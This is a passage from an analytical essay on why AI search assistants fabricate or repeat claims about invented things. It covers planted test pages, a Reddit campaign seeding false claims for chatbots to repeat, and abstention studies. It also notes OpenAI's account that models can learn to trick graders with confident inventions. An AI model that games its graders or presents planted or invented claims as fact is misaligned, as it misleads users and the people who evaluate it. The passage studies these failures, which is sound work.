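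The authors' employer has an obvious interest in the result, but they released their logs so that others could check the figures, and OpenAI's product came first on their main score. They also disclosed that OpenAI's and Google's products received instructions to rely on the documents, along with wording for declining. CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often even though its platform did not accept such an instruction.

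The logs also show that, outside the 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 289 times and gave no citations in 258 of those cases (89%). Do Rosario and colleagues conclude that it declines when its search finds nothing. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a reply that declines to answer is unlikely to cite anything even if the search returned documents.

Google's product reported retrieved passages on practically every request, as an embedding search would by default. So the two products may differ partly because Google's model almost never received an empty list, while the other model may often have received one. That can't fully explain Google's result, because the product also had an instruction to decline and almost never followed it.

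Retrieved passages did not show that an answer was right. On questions whose answers were in the collection, 98% of the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai's product cited sources, and all of the wrong answers from Google's had passages attached.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an earlier test on the open web, also found large differences in how readily products decline to answer. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published it in March 2025. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original article among its first three results.

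The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

These articles were real, so declining was also a failure, though a less misleading one. The test is relevant here because a tool that can't find a real article is in much the same position as one looking for an article that doesn't exist. When they failed, most of the tools were more likely to give a wrong answer than to say they couldn't identify the article. The products have changed a great deal since, so the percentages are out of date.

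### Explanations of sayings that nobody used

In April 2025, people noticed that they could make up a saying, type it into Google with the word "meaning", and get a confident explanation from AI Overviews. The best-known example was "you can't lick a badger twice". According to the overview, it meant that you can't trick the same person twice.

Google told Wired that when people make nonsensical or false-premise searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available. It added that AI Overviews sometimes also appear, to try to provide helpful context.

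That explains why the search results were poor, since they would have included pages about badgers and real proverbs but none about this phrase. It does not explain why the model presented the phrase as an established saying, when the lack of any page using it was a reason for doubt.

In Ars Technica, Kyle Orland defended some of the explanations as reasonable attempts to find meaning in the words. I think this is a fair defence of the explanation for "You can't lick a badger twice", because "lick" can mean "defeat" and a person who had to guess what the phrase meant might say something similar. Someone might also guess a meaning for PhantomBench's made-up terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", from the words in them.

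An AI overview is harder to defend when it adds a history to a made-up saying. Wired reported that Google's AI described "never throw a poodle at a pig" as a proverb with a biblical derivation. A reader can work out a possible meaning from the words alone, but the origin is a factual claim, and here it was false. An assistant could have said that it found no record of the saying, then offered a possible meaning.

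### How memory fills the gap

In all these cases, the model could draw on its training as well as the search results. In do Rosario and colleagues' test, the three products gave 74 answers to the questions that the collection could not answer, and 45 of them were correct. A model would rarely guess those facts by luck, so most of them must have come from training.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the same habit on a larger scale. It calls a set of documents sufficient for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them, and insufficient otherwise. A rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test examples, sorted the questions by whether their documents were sufficient.

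Documents can be highly relevant to a question and still not contain enough information to answer it. In their research summary *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error was supposedly named after. A page explaining what a 404 error is would be relevant but insufficient, while one naming the physics laboratory CERN would be sufficient.

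The definition is limited because it requires only that the documents support an answer, whether or not the answer is true. The page naming CERN counts as sufficient even though Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web there, has dismissed the story about the room as a myth.

The leading models in the study still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer them. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The documents listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to supply the role from memory. In other cases, the model guessed correctly between yes and no or picked the right reading of an ambiguous question.

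Filling gaps from memory is therefore often useful for real people and films, and a model that declined to answer whenever its documents were incomplete would lose many correct answers. But filling gaps this way is harmful when the name is invented.

Research on models' internals suggests how this gap-filling might work. When a language model recalls a fact about a name, components called attention heads extract information associated with that name. Ferrando and colleagues, who found the "known" and "unknown" components in Gemma 2 models, also found that these heads attend more to familiar names. Amplifying the "unknown" component reduced that attention, even for familiar names, and amplifying the "known" component increased it.

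Recognising a name seems to control how strongly the model tries to recall facts about it. If the "unknown" signal is too weak, the model may still try to recall facts and produce an answer that only fits the type of question, such as a plausible year. That last step is an inference, but it matches the experiment in which amplifying the "known" component made a model invent facts about a fictional basketball player.

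The smaller Gemma 2 model was also poor at reporting what it didn't know. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a player or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it had got every fact wrong about.

In a related model, Gemma 2B, the researchers did find some sign of uncertainty, a component that tended to be more active just before a wrong answer than before a right one. Comparing its activity before one right and one wrong answer would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time. The component was also active on ordinary web text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

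These experiments used small models from 2024 and did not involve retrieval. It would be useful to know whether putting a guide to Hong Kong's bookstores in the input weakens the "unknown" signal for Storyhouse.

### Whether extra text makes a model readier to answer

An invented answer comes from the model's memory, but a model answering without documents has the same memory and sometimes declines. Joren and colleagues suggest that documents make a difference because having any information in the input may raise the model's confidence. They compared how often three models declined with and without documents. The percentages are for FreshQA, a set of questions, many with answers that change over time.

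| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 18.6 |

The researchers present this as a loss of the ability to abstain, but the table alone is weak evidence for that. The documents were sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, so models had good reason to decline less often. A model that declined exactly when its documents were insufficient would have declined 22.6% of the questions. Overall, Gemini declined slightly less often than that, and the other two models declined more often. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed.

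Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, the weakest of the models they describe, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when it had no documents and 66.1% when it had documents without enough information to answer the question.

The first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those with insufficient documents, which may be harder. But a difference in difficulty can't account for the whole rise. Across the study's three sets of questions, the share with insufficient documents ranged from about 23% to 56%. Even if the share were 23% and all of Gemma's closed-book errors fell within that group, its closed-book error rate on the group would have been about 45% (10.2 divided by 0.226), still well below 66.1%.

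Larger models made fewer such errors but still made many. On 52 questions for which people had judged the documents insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong answer 40% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 15%. All three abstained on at least half of these questions. When the documents were sufficient, the error rate was much lower for Gemini (14%) and Claude (3%), but about the same for GPT-4o (13%).

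This evidence doesn't prove that confidence is the reason. A prompt that supplies documents and then asks a question implies that the answer is in them, and a model could be following that cue. The documents were also usually on a related subject, so they gave the model real facts to combine with its memory. To isolate the effect of the text itself, researchers would have to ask the same questions with no documents and with documents on an unrelated subject.

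The study also provides no direct evidence about invented names. The researchers left out FreshQA's questions with false premises, and the rest had real answers. The models date from 2024, but the 2026 test of commercial products suggests that at least one newer system still answers when its documents don't support an answer.

### Training that rewards an attempt

Training is the third likely cause. Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive to guess, which also applies after a failed search if the test gives credit only for an answer.

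OpenAI describes a further problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and a grader rewards the better ones. If the grader can't distinguish a real finding from an invented one, a confident invention may earn a high reward. For example, a grader that sees only the final reply can't detect that the search returned an error. OpenAI says that models may learn to trick their graders this way, even when the models' own reasoning indicates uncertainty.

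The drop in deception from o3 to GPT-5 fits this explanation, because OpenAI had begun to reward models for admitting failure. But many other things also changed between the two models, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from the new rewards.

A smaller experiment by Joren and colleagues better isolates the effect of training. They further trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions from one of two test sets. Each question came with retrieved documents and its correct answer. The documents were insufficient for many of the questions, but no example had "I don't know" as its answer.

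Before this training, the model abstained on 11.8% of questions in one set and 9.2% in the other. Afterwards, it never abstained in either. Its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6% in the first set and from 44.2% to 56.6% in the second. The researchers describe the training as unstable, and companies train their assistants on far more varied examples, so the effect may differ in size in commercial products.

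## When the web contains pages about the invented thing

A model that has learned to say when a search finds nothing can still mislead its user, because the web sometimes contains pages about an invented thing. Suppose somebody posts a short story set in Storyhouse, the imaginary Hong Kong bookstore, and gives the shop's opening year as 2011. When a user asks when Storyhouse opened, an assistant searches for the name, finds the story and answers "2011". The assistant did not make up the date or confuse Storyhouse with another shop, but it still presented an invented date as fact.

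A common way to look for fabrications is to compare each sentence of an answer with the retrieved text. This answer would pass because the date appears in the story, and the comparison doesn't check whether the source is true. To catch the error, the system would have to check who wrote the page, why they wrote it, and whether an independent source confirms it.

### Data voids

A data void is a search query for which little reliable material exists. Most invented names are data voids, because hardly anyone has a reason to write accurate pages about them. A false page about Storyhouse therefore has no competition, unlike a false page about a famous film, which competes with thousands of good ones.

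The BM25 formula for matching words shows how large the advantage is. In the imaginary collection of a million pages, "Storyhouse" appeared nowhere, and a guide to Hong Kong's bookstores came first with a score of 14.0. If one of the million pages contained the name, the weight of "Storyhouse" would be ln(1 + 999,999.5/1.5), or about 13.4, and only that page would benefit from it. If the page were of average length and also used "bookstore", "Hong" and "Kong" once each, it would score 27.4, almost twice the guide's score. Extra weight for rare words usually helps people find obscure real things, but here it puts the false page at the top.

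Some assistants also use very few pages. The search engine DuckDuckGo says the AI answers in its Search Assist feature always link to one or two sources. A single false page can therefore be half or all of the evidence for an answer.

An article in Scientific American describes a charity called the Brandon Hunter Foundation, which is missing from the US tax authority's list of charities and from the other official records where a charity should appear. Its only mention online is in an obituary. A search can return the obituary, but it's unlikely to return a page reporting that the foundation is missing from official records, because people rarely publish such pages.

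### Fan fiction, jokes and invented experts

In December 2024, Google's AI described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* that didn't exist, and the journalist Jason Schreier at first believed it. Willison (2024), in *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*, repeated the search and got the same result. The AI Overview gave the sequel a title, a plot about an older Mirabel and her grandson, and two directors. It also listed August 25, 2024, as a future release date.

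The date came from Idea Wiki, a site where fans post their own ideas for films and series. For the made-up sayings, by contrast, Google's system had no page about the phrase. Some of Willison's readers objected to the word "hallucination", because the model had followed its instructions and summarised the text Google's system gave it. Willison accepted that this was not a classic hallucination but still blamed the system as a whole. People often search for sequels that don't exist, so Google could reasonably have prepared for such searches.

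The release date, which had passed months earlier, was another clue available to the system. The wiki was also labeled as a collection of fan-created ideas, but the model may never have received that label. A search tool that passes on only the parts of a page that match the query can easily leave out a notice that the contents are fiction.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist told users that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the error partly to a coordinated campaign and partly to the AI's poor handling of several sources. The campaign came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group with 45,000 members, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Its members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them, whereas Idea Wiki's contributors were not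 trying to fool anyone.

One of the group's running jokes was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. A site called WKNA49 then ran a story about Trump's death, in which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had advised Trump that a bite from Vance would confer "superpowers". Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel, which seems to be a mistake, perhaps made because the name looks like an American television station's. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) describes the story as false and records that Search Assist cited the article alongside an unrelated ABC News report.

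A data void can exist even for someone as widely covered as Trump. Before the joke spread, reliable outlets had no reason to report that the president did *not* have rabies, so the pages that best matched "Trump", "died" and "rabies" were probably the false ones. The same applies to any invented event involving a famous person.

The ABC News link was a separate failure, because checking the report would have shown that it did not support the answer. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

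Other false pages look more ordinary. In June 2026, Techdirt republished a complaint by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation. Over two months, a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts who do not exist, with names such as Sarah Chen and Mikko Kopponen. After EFF contacted the site, it published quotes from an invented EFF executive director named Jared Cohen. Richman suspects that AI wrote the articles, but nobody at the site replied.

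Richman does not report that any assistant repeated the names. But an assistant asked about Kopponen could repeat the name without finding anything suspicious, because it is plausible that a news story would quote a digital-rights expert. Richman's complaint may have reduced the risk, because a search for the names can now find a page stating that the people do not exist.

People can fall for such pages too. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* is a blog post by someone who believed an AI-generated story about a media company that bought struggling newspapers and replaced their staff with AI. The purchases never happened. The story was decently written and seemed to have good citations, so a reader who trusted well-referenced pages would not have caught it. The blogger speculates that the site exists partly to feed false material to language models.

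### Pages planted as a test

To find out how little effort it takes to mislead an assistant, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The article ranked him first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place.

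Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking. According to Futurism, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews both repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data on search interest in the topic is a flat line.

The assistants that repeated the claim sometimes noted that it might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire" to the page, which seemed to remove the doubt. If so, the models could recognise a joke to some extent, but they relied on the page's author for whether it was one.

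Germain's second page is closer to the Storyhouse case because it listed people who do not exist, in this case traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. While interviewing Germain, Kendra Pierre-Louis of Scientific American typed "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" into Google. The AI Overview named a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic, and an Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami.

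Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to imitate Germain by publishing an article that named her the winner of a later hot-dog contest in Paris, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain guesses that this was mainly because more pages repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, an article exposing an invention can also help the invention rank highly.

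In a more elaborate test, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented "bixonimania", a condition that supposedly affects the eyelids of people who spend too long in front of screens. As she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she mentioned it on blogs and wrote preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it.

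The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". According to the methods section, the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements listed colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026), drawing on reporting by Nature, describes how four chatbots presented bixonimania as real within weeks, without expressing meaningful doubt. On April 13, 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it a rare disease. On April 27, Perplexity, an AI search engine, stated that it affected one person in 90,000. Gemini linked it to blue light and advised seeing an ophthalmologist, and ChatGPT suggested it to users who described eyelid problems.

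Osmanovic Thunström mostly attributes this to training data, and planned the experiment around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But at least some of the answers more likely came from live search, because developers usually take months to train and release a model, and the text that reached Copilot and Perplexity was only a few weeks old. The experiment can't settle this because nobody compared the same models with search switched on and off.

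When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms without naming the condition, the assistant first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. That order is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that the assistant can bring up an invented thing when the user hasn't asked about it.

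These tests show that a planted page can work and how quickly, but not how often, because people whose planted pages have no effect usually have no story to publish.

### Whether a published correction is enough

If a data void leads chatbots to repeat false pages, adding an accurate page should help. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this using its own articles. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each false claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing the article and again afterwards. Most of the errors they found concerned fake or mislabelled images and videos. Others concerned events that never took place, such as a confrontation in the House of Commons between the commentator Katie Hopkins and Muslim MPs.

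In an analysis published on August 28, 2026, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before its articles appeared and six from after. Five of the six were old errors that at least one model was still making. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which had originally attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check came out, Grok dropped the quotation but stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

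Corrections seem to help a good deal, and some of the improved answers cited Full Fact's articles. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window got it right the second time. But while Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to recognise a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission, two other Gemini models still described the image as real.

An assistant can also reject one invention and then repeat another. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

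Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so nobody can work out an error rate. It also had no comparison group of false claims that went uncorrected, and some answers might have improved anyway as other outlets covered the same stories. OpenAI objected that Full Fact used a developer interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT, and gave the models links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google made a similar complaint and added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the corrections were probably already online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before then.

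Full Fact's next study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, had a more favourable result. Over ten weeks, the charity repeatedly asked several chatbots 22 questions, including some on civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. The chatbots made mistakes, such as giving outdated figures, but none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. Official guidance on these topics is plentiful, whereas a fake picture may circulate for hours before anyone checks it. The difference in results fits the idea of a data void, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

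### Whether search has made assistants repeat more falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. Most of these claims are about real people and countries, though many describe events that never happened. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The figures are percentages of replies, and the last row is 100 minus the other two.

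| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 35 |
| Declined to answer | 31 | 0 |
| Debunked the claim | 51 | 65 |

NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search. It says chatbots used to decline questions about recent news, but now they search a web full of unreliable pages and repeat what they find. The planted-page tests show that this can happen, but the audit is much weaker evidence that search caused the increase.

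Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers gave chatbots web access in the same year that they made them readier to answer. A chatbot that stops declining to answer will make more errors even if it never searches.

That alone could produce the whole rise. If the chatbots did just as well in 2025 on the kinds of question they had already been answering, those would again have contributed 18 points of false replies. The other 17 points would then come from the 31% of questions that the chatbots used to decline. They would have got about 55% of those wrong and debunked the rest. The audit can't show whether this happened, because NewsGuard uses current claims and so doesn't ask the same questions each year.

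Search alone doesn't explain the results for individual products either. Perplexity has searched the web since its launch in 2022. According to The Decoder, it debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated nearly half of them a year later. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) notes that NewsGuard had no explanation for this change beyond users' complaints on Reddit. Mistral's rate of repeating false claims was 37% in both years.

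The average also varies between audits while search stays available. In NewsGuard's June 2025 audit, 28.49% of replies were false and 11.51% were refusals (NewsGuard, 2025). Two months later, the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time and never declined. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a false-reply rate of just over 28% across 11 chatbots. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) announces another round with the same 11 products but gives no overall rate. Each audit covers only about ten claims, so some of this variation may reflect which claims were in the news.

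The rates are also higher than an ordinary user should expect because of how NewsGuard words its questions. For each claim, one question is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates a malicious user trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test without the malicious wording. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six rejected the premise.

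NPR also tested ordinary search engines. A search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, so a model can do more than repeat what a search returns, at least when some accurate pages exist. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

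In one of the errors, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and it attributed the claim to a nonexistent 2025 report in the magazine *Le Point*. The claim came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian sites had spread. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

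Google objected that the test questions were rare and did not represent normal use. That is probably true, but data voids are most likely on rare questions, and people seldom ask about any particular invented thing. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

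### When fabrications become sources

Web search can return pages that repeat an AI assistant's earlier fabrication. An assistant invents a detail, somebody publishes the answer, and a second assistant finds the page and repeats the detail with a link. If somebody publishes that answer too, the next search finds two pages that seem to agree, although both come from the same invention.

The first step is well established, since models have fabricated details about invented names in repeated tests. Publication is also well documented. In May 2026, Techdirt reported that South Africa had used AI to write a national AI policy and had withdrawn it after the citations turned out to be fake. News-USA Today's nonexistent experts are probably another example.

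There is good evidence that assistants retrieve false pages and repeat them, but in the best-documented cases people wrote those pages. Fans imagined *Encanto 2*, and Germain made up the hula-hooping officers. An assistant would presumably treat model-written pages much the same way, since it usually cannot tell who wrote a page.

Bixonimania comes closest to completing the loop. After chatbots began to describe the disease, a peer-reviewed paper cited one of the fake preprints and called bixonimania an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, but she does not describe measuring their responses before and after it. She also invented the disease herself, so it did not begin as a model's fabrication.

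None of these cases shows a single fabrication passing from one model's answer to a published page and then into another model's answer. Such a chain would be hard to trace on the open web, where few publishers admit that a model wrote their text. Researchers could test for it by adding one model's fabrications to a closed document collection and then asking a second model about the invented names.

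## Whether turning search on reduces fabrication

Search can replace a guess with a fact, but it can also give an assistant near matches and false pages to repeat. Researchers would have to ask the same assistant about the same invented names with and without search to find out which effect is larger for nonexistent entities. Nobody seems to have published that experiment. Several studies come close, though their results seem at first to conflict.

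### What is known about invented names

The most direct evidence is Jung and Gonen's remark that commercial assistants with search often abstain when asked about invented names. They think this happens because the search finds no matches, but they didn't count how often the assistants abstained.

Jung and Gonen also give three reasons why search does not solve the problem. A search for a rare real term may return a few pages, but the model learned so little about the term in training that it may still fabricate. Searches in languages other than English may find too little about real things, so assistants abstain when they should answer. And some organisations can't let a model search the web at all, because of privacy, safety or cost. They point out that these organisations often work in fields where errors matter most, such as health care and national security.

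*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the point about languages. Six chatbots with web search were asked about same-day BBC stories in six languages. They answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. If a search can't find a Hindi article about a real village festival, the results look much like those for an invented festival.

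The missing experiment should not be hard to run. PhantomBench already supplies names of things that do not exist, and several developers let programmers switch search on and off. Researchers would also need to include obscure real names, to catch cases where a model denies that something real exists.

### Unanswerable questions with and without search

The closest published substitute for a direct test uses questions that have no good answer, only some of which involve things that don't exist. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) put 1,188 questions to nine language models, with and without a search tool. Half of the questions had answers and half did not, and the researchers matched the two halves for topic and length.

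The 594 unanswerable questions were of three kinds:

| Kind | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is unknown | 146 | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? |
| The question has a false premise | 192 | How many eggs do tigers lay? |
| The question is missing context | 256 | What is the capital of Georgia? |

In the main test, the search tool covered Wikipedia as of August 2025. It used embeddings to find the three closest passages for each query, and a model could search up to ten times per question. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply to an unanswerable question was an abstention. Replies that pointed out a false premise or asked for clarification counted as abstentions.

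With search, the models correctly answered an average of 68.8% of answerable questions, up from 55.5% without it. They abstained on an average of 47.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 54.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes, a 24.0% improvement and a 12.8% decline, which equal 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The published 54.7% also seems slightly too high, because the nine models' rates average 53.6%.

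One small model accounts for much of the decline. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | All unanswerable, no search | All unanswerable, search | False premise, no search | False premise, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.5 | 47.6 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
| o4-mini | 52.3 | 49.2 | 65.3 | 60.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 52.8 | 52.5 | 69.3 | 68.2 |
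| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 53.3 | 51.2 | 63.5 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.0 | 48.5 | 68.4 | 62.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 54.1 | 53.2 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.5 | 49.1 | 77.7 | 64.2 |
| Hermes 3 3B | 60.8 | 27.5 | 83.4 | 33.7 |

Hermes 3 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, abstained the most without search and by far the least with it. It also got only 35% of the answerable questions right without search, so it may have been declining questions of all kinds and then started answering all kinds once it had documents. Excluding Hermes, the average abstention rate falls only from 52.7% to 50.2% with search.

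The false-premise questions are the most relevant to nonexistent entities. With search, the average abstention rate on these questions fell from 69.6% to 60.7%, or from about 68% to 64% excluding Hermes. Most models became a little worse at rejecting false premises, but Kimi-K2 and the Thinking version of Qwen3 abstained slightly more often.

These figures probably understate the effect of actually searching, because "with search" only means that the model could search. Six of the models averaged 0.62 searches on the questions they handled correctly, so they presumably handled at least a third of those questions without searching.

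### Live web search had a larger effect

Xie and colleagues then gave six of the models, not including Hermes, four sources to search. Without search, these models abstained on an average of 52.5% of the unanswerable questions.

| Source | Answerable questions right (%) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4 | 50.2 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1 | 47.9 |
| A noisy collection of web pages, without Wikipedia | 70.1 | 50.1 |
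| Live web search | 72.3 | 46.5 |

With live web search, all six models abstained less often than without it, by 4 to 8 percentage points. I find this more persuasive than the main result because one unusual model can't explain it, and because live search is closer to what commercial assistants use.

The researchers suggest that models have trouble recognising when a question has no answer because the web offers such a mixture of claims. The noisy collection did less harm, perhaps because its results were so consistently poor that they gave the models little to build an answer from. Even so, the models did not stop quickly, and used about 3.6 times as much computation per correct response with this collection as with current Wikipedia.

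In a separate test, o4-mini used its built-in search tool. It abstained on 52.3% of the unanswerable questions when it could not search and on 46.3% when it could search up to 19 times. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at around seven searches. More searching doesn't seem to make a model more likely to abstain when there is no answer to find.

GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question if the user had first asked a series of answerable ones. An invented name would often come up this way in practice, since people mostly ask about real things.

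Some of the replies that Xie and colleagues published show how search can do harm. When they asked Kimi-K2 for the latest coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis without search, it answered that Atlantis has no accepted location because nobody has shown that it existed. After one search, it named the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising site and gave its latitude and longitude.

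When asked for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini replied without search that dragons are mythical. With search, it named two lizards, the Australian water dragon and the Chinese water dragon, and explained that they might eat the rat. The lizards are near matches for the request, but the model reversed which animal eats the other to make them fit.

### How closely these questions resemble invented names

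A model can abstain less often without fabricating more. The largest group of unanswerable questions lacked context, such as a question about the capital of Georgia that doesn't specify the country or the US state. A model that answers "Tbilisi" has failed to ask which one the user meant, but it hasn't made anything up. Models abstained on only 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it, which lowers the overall abstention averages.

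Some questions in that group come from an older test called ALCUNA. Jung and Gonen list it among tests that use artificial or hypothetical concepts, so the study may include questions about things that don't exist. But Xie and colleagues do not describe the ALCUNA questions that way or report separate results for them. Most of the false-premise questions are like the one about tigers, where the animal is real and only the eggs are imaginary. A model can reject that premise from general knowledge, as it can the false premises about law, but general knowledge would not help it with Storyhouse.

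The scoring may also have been slightly unfair to search. Under the judge's instructions, a reply does not count as an abstention if the assistant expresses uncertainty but keeps searching or trying to answer. A model without a search tool is less likely to lose points this way. A person who checked 100 of the judge's decisions agreed with 84 of them. That is enough agreement to detect Hermes's large drop, but it leaves some doubt about changes of one or two points.

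Unanswerable questions can become answerable, too. The researchers removed one about the death of a character in the television series *Outer Banks*, who was alive when an earlier team wrote the question but later died. A model with up-to-date search would have received no credit for describing the death correctly. They reviewed the unanswerable questions by hand to remove such cases, though they acknowledge that the set can still go out of date.

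### When the retrieved documents indicate that there is no answer

Negative evidence is a retrieved document indicating that a question has no answer or that its assumption is false. For the tiger question, it might be a page explaining that tigers give birth to live young. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the retrieved documents and grouped the unanswerable questions by how much negative evidence each search found. They call documents that support an answer "positive", but for an unanswerable question these documents are misleading.

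| Retrieved documents | Abstention rate across six models (%) |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20 |
| At least as many positive as negative | 36–57 |
| More negative than positive | 72–84 |
| Only negative | 89–99 |

The differences are very large for every model, which suggests that a model usually abstains if the documents give it a reason to. But only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained such negative evidence, since people mostly write about what they know.

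This is a correlation, however, and the documents may not be the cause. A question about tigers' eggs is easy to reject, and negative evidence about it is easy to find, so a model might have abstained without searching. A question with a subtler mistake may bring up only misleading pages, but it would also have been harder without search. When the researchers added negative documents to the collection, abstention rose by 3.6 percentage points on average, much less than one would expect from the table.

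The bottom of the range may be the most relevant part for invented names. Under the printed instructions, the judge answers only yes or no to whether a document contains evidence for abstaining. If a "no" was enough to make a document positive, the positive group would also include irrelevant documents. For example, a guide to Hong Kong's bookstores that never mentions Storyhouse would count as positive, even though it doesn't support any particular opening date.

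Most searches for an invented name would then fall into the group with the lowest abstention rates, because the evidence against Storyhouse is the absence of pages about it, and no single document shows that. That group consists of other kinds of questions, so I would not expect models to abstain on only 16% to 20% of invented names. But nothing in the table suggests that irrelevant results help as much as a document that corrects the mistake.

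### References that models make up themselves

In the cases so far, the user introduced the invented thing. Models also invent things on their own, such as academic papers to cite, and search has a much clearer benefit there.

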